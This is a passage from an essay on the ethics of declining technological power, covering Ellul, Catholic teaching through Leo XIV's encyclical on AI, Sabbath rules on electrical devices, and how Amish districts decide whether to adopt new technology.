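A believer can hold this position consistently, but Ellul did not always keep to it. Rognon also quotes him as writing that "only non-power has a chance to save the world", which recommends non-power for its results. His practical rule also depends on results. As Rognon states it, people should not pursue every innovation they could pursue when they are uncertain of its effects. The most likely way to reconcile these statements with his position is that Ellul refused to treat success as proof that an act is good, but still counted harm as a reason against it.

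The rule is also too vague to apply as it stands. If it forbids everything whose effects are uncertain, it would have stopped Pascal from building his calculating machine. Refusals have uncertain effects too, since a town that rejects a new water treatment doesn't know which illnesses will result. A milder version would only stop feasibility from counting in an innovation's favour when nobody knows what the innovation will do, so its promoters would need another reason to go ahead. This version is defensible, and it contradicts the default claim. But someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much, and in stating the rule Rognon doesn't say who.

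### The people a refusal leaves behind

A person who declines a power may abandon people it could have saved. Ellul Forum published Mark Baker's interviews with a former mayor in Honduras, given the pseudonym Eduardo, who had read Ellul as a young man. Eduardo describes a friend, a surgeon, who once had a girl on his operating table who had eaten half a banana from a rubbish dump. The banana contained rat poison, and she died. The surgeon decided that saving people one at a time was not enough and ran for office, though Eduardo tried to talk him out of it.

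Eduardo had been through it himself. As mayor he had helped poor families get land, but he came to enjoy power for its own sake, and ignored his mother and an errand-runner in his office when they told him he was changing. Then his own party turned on him. He went to jail on a charge of misusing public funds and only later cleared his name.

Afterwards he ran a bottle factory with 120 workers. He proposed paying them a bonus for output above a set level, but the company refused. So he offered them new bicycles at a reduced price. The workers turned these down and asked for an emergency loan fund, which he set up. They began to teach one another, and production rose. After eighteen months the owner agreed to the bonus, because his larger profits were about to cost him a lot more in tax.

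Eduardo's story supports Ellul's view of what power does to the person who holds it, but it does not show that other people are better off when well-meaning candidates stay out of office. The poor families got their land from a mayor, and Eduardo kept a manager's authority in the factory, although he used it to let the workers overrule him.

Ellul can answer that non-power rules out only power for its own sake. A doctor with a cure should use it, as Jesus used his power to heal, and letting patients die to avoid being powerful would be neglect. This answer keeps the principle from being cruel, but also weakens it considerably. Nearly everyone who builds something powerful says it will help people, and most probably believe it, so a rule that allows whatever serves life and love excludes very little unless someone checks their claims.

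### States and firms

Ellul scorned the idea that "man" must master technique, and asked which man people had in mind. In the 1983 essay, he wrote that politicians do not understand technique and that each specialist understands only a tiny part of it. He thought expert councils, international commissions and treaties had often served only to show their own importance. Gill quotes him as saying that everything "depends entirely on the individual".

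Even if nobody can steer technique as a whole, an institution can clearly refuse to do a particular thing, by the definition above. Many states could torture prisoners but have bound themselves never to do it, even when torture might produce useful information. A refusal written into law can outlast the officials who made it.

It is harder to say whether officials are entitled to refuse, because by not defending their citizens they would risk other people's lives and not only their own. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made this point in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), citing the maxim that no one has a right to be unselfish with other people's interests. The Gospel scenes do not answer the objection, because Jesus was not risking anyone else's safety. A government could answer it by first asking its citizens for their consent.

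Canada came close to such a test in 1963. Its prime minister, John Diefenbaker, kept putting off a decision to accept American nuclear warheads for missiles already in place. His government fell, and Lester Pearson won the election that followed and accepted the warheads. In dismay, the philosopher George Grant wrote *Lament for a Nation* (1965), which treated Diefenbaker's defeat as the end of Canada's independence.

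A firm's managers also act for other people, and they need the owners' consent. The owner of the Honduran factory agreed to share his gains only once sharing cost him little. By Ellul's standard, that was just good business, and so is restraint that a company adopts to protect its reputation.

### If technique is autonomous, how can anyone refuse it?

In a passage Nordenhaug quotes from *The Technological Society*, Ellul wrote that every technical means has a purpose built into it, and that when this competes with the purpose of its users, "it is always the intrinsic finality which carries the day". If he is right, no refusal of technology can succeed. Some early readers felt paralysed. Marques-Rollison reports that John Wilkinson, who translated the book into English, compared its effect to an infectious disease, because people who discussed the book could not get beyond it. Ted Kaczynski,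 the American mathematician who sent bombs through the post, found its argument wholly convincing. Marques-Rollison thinks that almost any of Ellul's theological books would have challenged Kaczynski's case for violence.

Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. In an interview with David Menninger, which Gill quotes, he said he had described how things would go "as long as man does nothing". He compared himself to Marx, who told workers that their situation was hopeless so that they would look for a way out. On this account, people can end the autonomy of technique by acting.

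But he also believed they could not act freely without outside help. Ellul thought that people whose whole upbringing had adapted them to technique could find no fixed point within their own society from which to judge it, just as a passenger needs a fixed point outside a train to judge its speed. He thought God supplied that point. On this view, a Christian lives under necessity and in freedom at the same time. Rognon traces this idea to Kierkegaard, who left the contradictions of a life unresolved, and contrasts it with Hegel's belief that history reconciles them at a higher stage.

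Gill defends Ellul as a kind of prophet who exaggerated to provoke, while conceding that as a teacher Ellul "leaves something to be desired". But if "always" was a prophet's exaggeration, readers cannot also take it as a finding about how technique behaves.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek would reject the idea of a point outside the train. Nordenhaug reports that, for Verbeek, technologies shape people's choices so thoroughly that there is no "outside" from which to decide whether to use them. Verbeek thinks people can still gain freedom by recognising how particular devices influence them. Nordenhaug finds him closer to Ellul than he looks, since both believe that freedom lies in a relation, which for Verbeek is between people and their devices and for Ellul is between people and God.

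On Ellul's account, people without his faith cannot escape technology's power. This seems too bleak, and his own life counts against it. In the 1970s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau, an agnostic, campaigned against the French state's plans to develop the Aquitaine coast for tourism.

### Grant, Schuurman and Weil

Grant, an Anglican, accepted much of Ellul's diagnosis but thought that freedom was part of the problem. In *Technology and Empire* (1969) he argued that technique grows out of modern people's view of themselves as free to make themselves and their world, so more of that freedom could not be the cure. Restraint, in his view, requires a good that people do not invent and that has a claim on them whether they choose it or not. He and Ellul disagree less than this suggests, because Ellul's freedom in Christ is not freedom to make oneself. Still, Grant could explain more plainly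 than Ellul why a particular act is wrong.

Egbert Schuurman, a Dutch engineer and Reformed philosopher who sat for many years in his country's senate, criticised both enthusiasts who expected technology to solve everything and thinkers, including Ellul, who saw it mainly as a threat to freedom. He made this case in *Technology and the Future*, first published in Dutch in 1972, where he blamed the ambition to bring everything under technical control. He still believed that God asks people to make things, and he later proposed a well-tended garden, instead of the machine, as the model for technology. Ellul had used the garden of Eden to argue that human work is useless. Schuurman's model gives engineers an idea of good work, which Ellul seldom offered, but it is less help in deciding when to stop.

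Simone Weil, a French philosopher from a Jewish family who was strongly drawn to Catholicism, had described an idea very like non-power before her death in 1943. In an essay published in *Waiting for God*, she cited the Athenians in Thucydides, who tell the weaker Melians that everyone, by a necessity of nature, commands wherever he has the power. Their claim is close to Gabor's law, applied to armies. Weil thought that justice requires the stronger side to behave as though the two were equal. She believed that God had done something similar in creating the world, by drawing back so that other things could exist. In *Gravity and Grace* she wrote that to hold back from using all one's power is to "endure the void", which only grace makes possible.

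Weil's version has one clear advantage over Ellul's, because the restraint she describes makes room for somebody, and we can ask whether that person is better off for it. Standing back does the weaker side no justice when it needs defending. Weil had been a pacifist for much of the 1930s, but she abandoned pacifism after Hitler's army entered Prague in March 1939.

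## Catholic teaching on the possible and the permitted

Ellul let each Christian decide which powers not to use, but the Catholic Church has offices that answer such questions for its members. Since the 1980s, those offices and successive popes have repeatedly rejected the permission claim, teaching that being able to do something does not make it right.

Hardly anyone holds that claim literally, so denying it settles little. To rule out a particular capability, the Church needs a further premise about what human beings are or what power does to them. Catholic writers have offered several such premises since 1950, and most of the serious disagreement is about them.

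### Guardini on power

Romano Guardini, a priest born in Verona who spent his career in Germany, gave later popes much of their language on the subject. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950) he argued that modern people had seen every increase in power as progress. Two world wars and the atomic bomb had made that hard to believe, but he thought people still lived as though it were true.

Guardini defined power more carefully in a companion book, *Die Macht* (1951). Power requires a force that can change things and someone who is conscious of it and sets it a goal. He would not have called a flood that destroys a town power, since nobody aims it. Power is neither good nor bad until a person directs it, and somebody is always answerable for it. He worried about large organisations in which everyone carries out a task and nobody feels that they have decided anything.

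Guardini's remedy was training in asceticism, the monks' word for regular practice in self-denial, which he thought citizens and officials needed too. Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, quotes a line that Pope Francis borrowed from him: "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". In his letters from Lake Como in the 1920s, Guardini mourned the old landscape as industry spread into it, but he did not oppose machines. He told his readers that they belonged to the new age and should help to shape it.

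This is more hopeful than Ellul's account, because people can learn to use power well, whereas Ellul's technique follows its own course until someone breaks with it. But self-denial teaches people how to refuse without telling them what they should refuse, and a disciplined physicist may give up sleep and family life to build a bomb.

### The instruction on embryos

In 1987 the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, applied the principle to fertility medicine in its *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin*, usually known by its Latin title, *Donum Vitae*. Joseph Ratzinger, who headed the office, signed it. Doctors had been able to fertilise a human egg in a dish and bring the child to birth since 1978. *Donum Vitae* concedes that they can do this and continues, in a key sentence included in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Vatican Statement*: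 "But what is technically possible is not for that very reason morally admissible."

That sentence does not settle whether fertilisation in a dish is wrong, so the Congregation relied on two other premises. The first was that everyone must treat an embryo as a person from conception, which rules out discarding embryos, freezing them or experimenting on them in ways that do not serve their own good. The second was that a child should come from the sexual union of its married parents, which doctors may assist but not replace. The first premise alone would allow a clinic to make a single embryo from a husband and wife and implant it safely, so the Congregation needed the second to reject that case too.

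The Congregation also rejected cloning. The fertility clinic that clones its patients would be acting wrongly under both premises, because it would make a child without sexual union and would almost certainly lose many embryos before it succeeded. People who accept neither premise might still object to cloning because of the danger to the child, but they would probably allow ordinary fertility treatment. More than ten million children have been born through such treatment, many of them to Catholic parents. Those parents can agree with the Congregation that being able to do something does not make it permissible, and still think its view of embryos was wrong.

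Twenty-one years later the Vatican returned to the subject in *Dignitas Personae* (2008), which quotes the earlier instruction's demand for "unconditional respect" for the embryo. By then clinics had frozen very large numbers of embryos, many of which the parents no longer wanted. The Congregation considered options such as giving them to researchers or to other infertile couples, found a moral objection to each, and concluded that the injustice could not be put right. This is the most severe form of Winner's requirement claim, in which people who adopt a technology may incur obligations that they have no acceptable way of meeting by their own standards. They can avoid this only before they begin using the technology.

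### When ability becomes its own norm

In a lecture at Subiaco, near Rome, on 1 April 2005, less than three weeks before he became pope, Ratzinger tried to explain why the permission claim appeals to people. He began by saying that human power over matter had grown in the previous century, but he thought moral strength had not kept up. In the later part of the lecture, which Zenit translated under the title *Europe's Crisis of Culture*, Ratzinger (2005) argued that a culture that makes freedom its highest value loses the distinction between knowing how to do something and being allowed to do it. In such a culture, he argued, any prohibition looks like an attack on freedom, and ability becomes its own norm. His examples were cloning, using some people as stores of organs for others, and building atomic bombs.

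The explanation is ingenious, but it misdescribes most defenders of freedom. John Stuart Mill, the usual authority for liberals, held that society may forbid acts that harm other people, and liberal countries ban the sale of organs. Their disagreement with Ratzinger is narrower and concerns technologies that harm no one without consent. A follower of Mill has no ground for banning such a technology, while Ratzinger may still think using it is wrong because of what it does to the people who choose it. Fertility treatment for a married couple is an example if an embryo is not yet a person.

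Ratzinger also moved from permission to inevitability when he said that people know how to clone human beings and therefore do so. A South Korean team had announced cloned human embryos and stem cells the year before, but investigators later found that it had fabricated its central results, and nobody had credibly reported a cloned child. Many governments had already banned reproductive cloning. His example therefore better supports the view that people can decline to use an attractive capability when enough of them dislike it.

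As a remedy, Ratzinger suggested that people who could not believe in God should live as though he existed. Enlightenment philosophers had tried to find moral rules that would hold even if God did not exist, and Ratzinger thought they had failed. An atheist could accept his proposal as a discipline, much as a judge presumes a defendant innocent before knowing the facts, but would need to know which of God's supposed commands to follow. Believers themselves disagree about fertility treatment, for example.

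As Benedict XVI, he treated technology more warmly in the sixth chapter of his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*, calling it a profoundly human reality and connecting it with God's command to till and keep the garden. He thought people go wrong when they become so absorbed in how to do things that they stop asking why, which is close to Ozbekhan's complaint about planners who start from what is feasible. Earlier in the encyclical he warned against the opposite mistake of longing for a return to nature. In his view, both enthusiasts and romantics avoid judging particular technologies, because they have approved or condemned them all in advance.

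### The technocratic paradigm

Pope Francis extended the criticism from individual acts to a way of thinking. He had begun a doctoral dissertation on Guardini in the 1980s, and Gascoigne's *Pope Francis’ Critique of the ‘Technocratic Paradigm’* starts its outline of the pope's argument with Guardini's influence. The theologian Michael Hanby, in the journal *Communio*, considers the technocratic paradigm a central teaching of Francis's 2015 encyclical and a real development of what John Paul II and Benedict had taught.

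The technocratic paradigm is Francis's name for letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. In *Laudato si'*, Francis (2015) described someone who approaches the world as shapeless material and gains control over it step by step through rational procedures. He argued that the same attitude spreads to politics and the economy, where firms accept each new technology for profit and hardly consider its effect on people. Eight years later, he wrote that the underlying error is to think "as if reality, goodness and truth automatically flow from technological and economic power".

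This resembles Ellul's concept of technique, but Francis was more specific about who benefits. He wrote that the small group with the knowledge and money to use new powers dominates everyone else. He was also more confident that people can change direction. He wrote that people needed to slow down, though nobody was proposing a return to the Stone Age, and that they were free enough to limit and direct technology.

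Francis applied this to genetically modified crops, declining to make a general judgement about them. He noted that nobody had conclusively shown the cereals to be harmful to eat, that breeders had altered species for thousands of years, and that in some regions the new crops had helped the economy. But he also noted that small farmers often lost their fields to a few large owners and became casual labourers or moved to the slums. He thought seeds that produce infertile plants would make this worse, because farmers would have to buy new seed from large producers. He wanted farmers, consumers, scientists and people living near sprayed fields to take part in the decision, with reliable information and independent research to draw on.

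In the same pages Francis wrote that human creativity "cannot be suppressed", and that people with a gift for science should be as free to use it for others as artists are to use theirs. This is close to the default claim, that whoever would refuse a technology must justify the refusal. But in a later chapter he reversed the burden for projects that may do serious and irreversible damage. If the available information suggests such a risk, the authorities should stop or change the project even without conclusive proof, and its proposers must show that it is safe. This is close to Lenk's position, in which the burden of proof also grows with the size and permanence of the possible harm. But refusing a project can also do lasting damage, and Francis's rule, like Ellul's on uncertain innovations, doesn't specify how strong the information must be before it applies.

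In *Laudate Deum*, a shorter text on climate change, Francis (2023) connected the technocratic paradigm with artificial intelligence. He wrote that AI and other recent innovations start from the idea of a human being without limits, whose abilities technology can expand for ever. He argued that "not every increase in power represents progress for humanity", and gave the examples of technologies that people admired and then used to drop atomic bombs and annihilate ethnic groups. He said that people had become "highly dangerous beings" without noticing.

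His hopes rested on agreements between states and on public pressure. He praised the Ottawa process, in which campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Many of the states that joined could make mines and agreed to destroy the stocks they had, so the treaty is an example of non-power on a large scale. But the United States, Russia and China did not join.

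### Babel and Jerusalem

In January 2025 two Vatican offices published *Antiqua et Nova* (Vatican, 2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence. The note presented human skill as a gift that glorifies God "when used rightly", and observed that AI can produce text and images with a speed and skill that often surpass people's. It repeated that a technical advance is not automatically human progress and warned that a society which puts its own artefact in God's place commits idolatry. It described AI as a more seductive idol than a statue because AI can speak, or seem to. It also mentioned artificial general intelligence, a single system able to do any intellectual task that people can, and the speculation that it might lead to superintelligence.

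Pope Leo XIV discussed the subject in much more depth in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, 2026), in which Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution by defending workers' rights to earn fair wages and form associations. Soon after his election, Leo XIV had said that he chose his name partly because AI was bringing another such revolution.

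He opens with two biblical building projects. In Genesis, people who share one language set out to build a city and a tower that will reach heaven, to make a name for themselves. God sees that "nothing that they propose to do will now be impossible", confuses their speech and scatters them. In the other story, Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, goes home to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. Priests, goldsmiths and perfume-makers each take a stretch, many of them the part in front of their own houses. When poorer families complain that they had to mortgage their fields for food, Nehemiah makes the rich give the land back.

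Leo writes in paragraph 9 that the primary choice is not between yes and no to technology. In the stories of Babel and Nehemiah, the choice is about how people build and for whom. The builders of Babel want fame, while Nehemiah's neighbours need a wall and share the work. A Catholic engineer therefore has no reason to feel guilty about her profession, but she cannot defend a project merely by pointing out that the Church approves of technology.

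The comparison between Babel and Nehemiah's wall has limits. Some biblical scholars, among them Theodore Hiebert, think the Babel story explains why the world has many peoples and languages and is not about the sin of pride. If so, the builders are a poor example of wrongdoing. A more serious problem for the case for restraint is that nobody in either story chooses not to build something they could build. God stops the tower, and Nehemiah finishes his wall in fifty-two days. King David is a closer precedent. He wants to build a temple and has the means, but he leaves it to his son when a prophet tells him that God does not want it from him.

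In the third chapter Leo adopts Francis's idea of the technocratic paradigm, and in paragraphs 92 to 94 he argues that more power is not necessarily better. A reasonable objection is that a new ability should leave a person no worse off, and may leave her better off, because she can always decline to use it. This is true of a single person who always chooses well. It often fails for people who give way to temptation, and it fails among rivals even when all of them are sensible. If two neighbours are quarrelling and one buys a gun, the other has a reason to buy one too, and both are then in more danger although neither has fired. Leo's claim is strongest for powers that rivals feel they must match, and weakest for something like a better microscope.

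He then defends human limits as goods in paragraphs 118 to 122. This goes beyond Ellul's non-power, because people cannot help many of their limits, such as needing sleep, growing old and depending on others. The idea that such limits can be good directly answers the picture of a human being without limits that Francis attributed to the makers of AI. This defence of limits has some merit, since friendship would mean less between people who never needed one another.

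But short sight is also a human limit, and nobody thinks it wrong for opticians to correct it. Francis himself quoted the biblical saying that God created medicines out of the earth and that a sensible man will not despise them. A defender of limits therefore has to distinguish the limits that belong to a good human life from the misfortunes that spoil it. Mortality is probably the hardest case, because every disease is an evil that doctors should treat, and successfully treating them all would eliminate much of what we call growing old. The Church lets the dying refuse treatment in some circumstances, so it doesn't require every feasible extension of life, but its rules on refusal don't settle whether a much longer life would be bad.

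### Adopting AI and developing it

In paragraph 106 Leo warns that the changes AI brings will be "presented as necessary and inevitable". He is criticizing the claim of inevitability, or at least how people use it. A company that tells its staff that AI is coming anyway has usually made a decision and is describing it as something outside its control. Leo words the warning carefully and doesn't commit himself to the view that nothing about AI is inevitable. Part of a change may really be unavoidable, and people may still exaggerate how much.

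The same paragraph refers to a slower pace in "adopting" AI. Some news reports said that the pope had urged slower development, which is a different request. Laboratories develop AI, while hospitals, schools and ministries adopt it by starting to use it. A hospital could follow the paragraph's advice and spend three years testing a diagnostic system before relying on it, while the laboratory that made the system trained three that were more powerful. Slow adoption would reduce the laboratory's income and might therefore slow its research, but investors who expect large profits later can keep funding the research in the meantime.

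The difference affects what a Catholic can claim the pope has said. Declining a capability includes both not developing it and not using it, but paragraph 106 directly supports only caution about use. As several commentators have noted, Leo does not mention artificial general intelligence in the encyclical, although the two Vatican offices had done so sixteen months earlier. Someone who thinks laboratories should stop short of superintelligence may find support in his remarks about power and limits, but Leo does not draw that conclusion there. His later remarks about a pause in AI carry less doctrinal weight than an encyclical does.

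In paragraph 107, Leo calls for a politics "capable of slowing things down". Ellul relied on individuals, but Leo assigns the task to public authorities, which can act for people who have no say in what a company releases. A government needs this ability even if it doesn't use it every time. At present, many governments would struggle to acquire it because they depend on the companies concerned for expertise.

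Paragraph 110 uses the word "disarming" for AI. A country that disarms still exists and trades with its neighbours, so the word is consistent with paragraph 9, where the choice is not whether to have technology at all. Disarmament also lasts only if it is mutual, and negotiators have to agree on what counts as a weapon. A laboratory cannot tell from the word alone which systems it should not build.

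Leo turns to weapons themselves in the fifth chapter. Earlier papal statements on them had been unusually specific. In June 2024, Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life and asked them to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *Antiqua et Nova* repeated the appeal. The ban would rule out a particular capability, but a state could accept it and still use AI to find targets for a human officer to approve.

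Catholic teaching can condemn having a power as well as using it, as the popes came to do with nuclear weapons. In 1982 John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could still be morally acceptable if it was a step towards disarmament. In Hiroshima in 2019, after decades in which the hoped-for disarmament had not come, Francis called possessing nuclear weapons immoral, as well as using them. He had earlier mentioned the risk that one might go off by accident, which exists whatever the owner intends.

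### Is there a test?

One complaint is that the Church rejects the technological imperative without providing a test for which capabilities to forgo. A research director could learn from these texts that feasibility is not permission, that power without self-control is dangerous, and that people should not believe every claim of inevitability. She could agree with all of this, still not know which projects to cancel, and build whatever she liked. Francis declined to judge genetic modification as a whole, and Leo declined to choose between yes and no.

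The best reply is that the Church's social teaching provides the test, and *Magnifica Humanitas* sets out that teaching before discussing AI. In his second chapter, Leo includes the equal dignity of all human beings among the foundations, and the common good and subsidiarity among the principles that follow. The Vatican's development office, introducing the document on its website, calls human dignity "the criterion to orient technical progress".

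The principle of dignity rules out any act that treats a person as a product or a tool, whatever the benefit to others. This is why Francis did not ask how many soldiers' lives an autonomous weapon might save. The Second Vatican Council defined the common good as the social conditions that allow groups and individuals to flourish more fully. Pursuing it requires weighing gains and losses, but large gains for the majority do not make up for the ruin of a few. Subsidiarity, which Pius XI defined in 1931, means that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. A technology can violate it by taking decisions away from people who were making them well.

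The infertile seeds that Francis discusses are a good test of these criteria. Dignity does not rule them out, because making a sterile plant does not in itself degrade anyone. Their effect on the common good is uncertain, since better harvests might outweigh the harm to small farmers in some places. Subsidiarity is the clearest objection, because farmers who save seed from one harvest decide for themselves what to sow in the next, and sterile seed transfers that decision to a company. The criteria therefore count heavily against this technology, but the Church could still accept drought-resistant wheat, provided that farmers can keep its seed.

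Others reached the same conclusion independently of the Church. In 1998, an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture patented a method for making sterile seed. After protests from farmers, Monsanto, which was then trying to buy the company, promised in 1999 not to sell such seed. The following year, the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty recommended that governments hold off approving it. The criteria thus identify at least one capability that people chose not to use.

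These three criteria are less useful when one capability has many uses. Sterile seed does one thing, and everyone can see whom it would affect. A method for editing genes might cure an inherited disease or produce a weapon, and a general-purpose AI system has more uses than anyone can list. Respect for dignity can rule out some of these uses, but anyone deciding whether to forgo the capability itself has to compare all of them, including some that nobody has thought of. Two bishops could apply the same criteria to the same laboratory and disagree because one expects more cures and the other more weapons.

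Guardini's definition of power as neither good nor bad until somebody directs it makes it harder for a Catholic to condemn a power before anyone has used it. One way is to show that the power has no acceptable use, as the Congregation believed of cloning children. The other is to show that merely having it does harm, through accidents, through the fear it creates in rivals, or because those who hold it cannot in practice be restrained. Francis came to think this of nuclear weapons, but he had more than seventy years of their history to judge from.

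## How religious communities decline technology

Catholic teaching offers reasons for declining a technology, but seldom a method that a parish could follow. Members of some religious communities regularly refrain from things they could easily do, and they have rules about when to refrain, which exceptions to allow and who may change the rules. Ellul recommended such restraint, which he called non-power, but he wrote less about how a group could maintain it for generations.

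### The Sabbath

From Friday evening to Saturday night, observant Jews avoid thirty-nine kinds of work listed in the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about the year 200. *The Use of Electrical and Electronic Devices on Shabbat* (Nevins, 2012), a ruling for Judaism's Conservative movement, sorts the list by purpose. Eleven kinds go into making bread, thirteen into making clothes, nine into hunting animals and preparing their hides as parchment, and five into making tools and shelter. The thirty-ninth is carrying things from one domain to another, such as from a house into the street.

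The rabbis saw nothing wrong with doing the work forbidden on the Sabbath during the rest of the week. Most of them came to believe that the list of forbidden work matched the tasks the Israelites did to build the tabernacle, their portable sanctuary in the desert, and that even this work had to stop for the Sabbath.

Whether an act counts as work on the Sabbath depends mainly on whether it makes a lasting change to material things. Tying a permanent knot counts as work, but tying a shoelace does not. The rabbis also extended the list of forbidden work by resemblance, so watering a plant is forbidden, like sowing seed, because both make something grow.

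Abraham Joshua Heschel, a Polish-born rabbi who taught in New York, gave the best-known modern interpretation of the Sabbath in *The Sabbath* (1951). The blog post *conquering space at the expense of time* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he called gaining control of the world of space "certainly one of our tasks", so he did not condemn technology. By space he meant the realm of things, which people acquire by spending time, and he thought life went wrong when acquiring them became the only concern. He called the Sabbath "a palace in time" and, in a passage reprinted by Sefaria, described it as a day when people stop "worshipping the idols of technical civilization". Ellul also compared technology to an idol, but Heschel could point to a day each week when people find out whether they can stop.

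Heschel also rejected the most obvious defence of the practice, that a day's rest sends people back to work stronger. Philo, a Jewish philosopher in Roman Alexandria, had used this argument to answer critics. Heschel thought it was Aristotle's view and not the Bible's, because the weekdays exist for the sake of the Sabbath. In practice, anyone who rests only to work better has a reason to give up the Sabbath as soon as another schedule gets more done.

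The main exception is for saving life. Heschel quotes the rabbinic rule that if there is even the slightest possibility that a life is at stake, "one may disregard every prohibition of the law". The rabbis settled the matter in advance and told people to act even when in doubt, so a surgeon called to an emergency operates, and nobody thinks she has compromised her observance.

### Switches and doors

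The Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic debate, has no direct precedent for electricity. Broyde and Jachter (1991) explain that the incandescent bulb was the easier case. Current heats its metal filament until it glows, and the medieval authority Maimonides had counted heating metal this way as lighting a fire, so nearly all rabbis forbade switching on a bulb on the Sabbath.

Although a fan gives no light and is not meant to give heat, rabbis have offered seven different reasons for not using one on the Sabbath. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz argued that closing a circuit is a kind of building, because it turns a useless wire into a working one. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach replied that opening and closing a switch is no more building than opening and closing a door, since people do both all day. Most authorities sided with Auerbach, who also rejected the other technical reasons and concluded that using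 a fan was permissible in principle.

Even so, he would not allow it without great need. He feared that people would go on to switch on lights, and he thought they should respect a tradition that observant Jews had kept and nearly all rabbis had approved. Rabbis still debate the question. According to JTA's *Can Electronics Ever Mix With Shabbat?* (2012), Nevins ruled that operating a circuit is not inherently forbidden but that using an appliance to do forbidden work is. A later Orthodox ruling, *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat* (2025), also holds that electricity in itself is no problem.

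Many observant Jews have thus kept a ban for about a century while their experts disagreed about the reason for it. Nevins doesn't think the whole ban is legally necessary, but he notes that even a toddler can learn it and that it keeps people well away from acts that are forbidden. He also mentions disabled people who need powered devices, and households that leave lights and air conditioners running all day because nobody may touch the switch. A ban without an agreed reason partly resembles the taboos to which Mumford compared the technological imperative. But Auerbach said openly which part of the rule rested on custom, which made that part easier to set aside when someone had an urgent need.

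Observant Jews also distinguish between operating a device and benefiting from it. On the Sabbath they leave the refrigerator on, and a timer set on Friday can turn the lamps off at midnight. Nevins warns that using too many timers, though permitted, can spoil the atmosphere of the day.

### Fasting and digital sobriety

Christian fasting works in a similar way. Orthodox Christians who keep the full fast give up meat, eggs and dairy on most Wednesdays and Fridays and during several longer seasons, including Lent. The Church has insisted since antiquity that these foods are good. In the fourth century a council at Gangra, in what is now Turkey, condemned anyone who claimed that devout Christians had no hope of salvation because they ate meat. Priests commonly relax the fast for people who are ill or pregnant.

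Bartholomew, the Patriarch of Constantinople and the most senior Orthodox bishop, has applied this discipline to consumption in general. In a speech in Santa Barbara in 1997, he linked *enkrateia*, the Greek ideal of self-control, to leaving enough of the earth's resources for others. Pope Francis quoted him in *Laudato si'* as saying that asceticism means learning "to give, and not simply to give up". As in Weil's idea of drawing back, restraint here benefits someone else. The Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, also Orthodox, argued in the 1970s that nations should practise self-limitation too. He wanted his own country to give up expanding abroad and develop its empty north-east.

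Pope Leo calls restraint with devices "digital sobriety". In The Catholic Herald's *Answering Pope Leo's call for digital sobriety* (2026), Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies argues that the Church should focus on screens because people encounter AI through them. He cites his institute's survey of 24,000 American parents, which found that nearly half of three-year-olds use a tablet. Mitchell East, a minister in Oklahoma, goes further in Christianity Today's *We're Asking the Wrong Tech Question* (2025). He wants Christians to ask whether to use a technology before asking how, and suggests that they abstain from AI for a while, though he does not claim that AI is evil in itself.

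A fast, however, has set dates and a list of foods. Someone who resolves to be sober with her phone still has to decide how much use is enough, usually while she is using it. Digital sobriety will probably remain a private resolution until families or parishes agree on particular hours and devices.

### How an Amish district decides

The Amish, who descend from the Anabaptist Protestants of sixteenth-century Europe, have gone furthest in making decisions about technology together. According to Elizabethtown College's *Technology*, they do not consider technology evil in itself, but fear that some of it would weaken local ties and draw them into the surrounding society. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, Nolt writes that they worry most that a device can make people self-reliant, so that they stop needing one another.

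Each congregation, or district, has its own Ordnung, a body of rules that members rarely write down. A new device usually reaches it as follows:

1. A member starts using the device. In The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes a bishop who agrees to a trial on condition that the member will give the thing up if the church asks. Nolt describes something looser, in which people experiment wherever the Ordnung is silent.
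2. Neighbours and ministers watch what happens to the member's family and to the district, sometimes for years.
3. People talk it over informally and take note of what nearby districts are doing. The bishop can slow the discussion down but cannot decide for the church.
4. Twice a year, before communion, the members review the Ordnung. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants a change.
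5. Members then comply. As Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* explains, they promised at baptism to obey the Ordnung, and those who break the promise face discipline and perhaps excommunication.

Kelly's account of the bishop is a sketch of the typical case, but Kelly also reports a real decision. Some Amish farmers got credit cards and ran up debts that their relatives had to help pay. After a trial period, the elders ruled against the cards.

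The telephone shows how haphazard the process can be. Farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, were using barbed-wire fences as telephone lines by the 1890s, and some Old Order Amish families later put telephones in their homes, though nobody had approved a trial. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Old Order man's account, in which two women gossiped on a shared line about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and the ministers decided that if people were going to use telephones like that, "we would better not have them".

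Some members refused to give up their telephones, and in 1910 the church split and lost a fifth of its people. The group that left attributes the split more to a dispute over shunning, the practice of avoiding excommunicated members, than to telephones. Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, sees a deeper reason for the telephone ban than gossip. Old Order life depended on visiting and talking face to face, and the telephone turned people's attention from the home to the outside world.

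The ban covered telephones in the home but still allowed calls. Families began to share a telephone in a small hut at the end of a lane, and most Old Order districts allowed this by 1950, according to Miller (2011) in *Technological Prudence*. A young Amish man named Moses told Miller why the telephone was kept at a distance: "If you walk a quarter mile, you don't use it as much." Families could still call a doctor or a customer, but the walk made chatting a nuisance.

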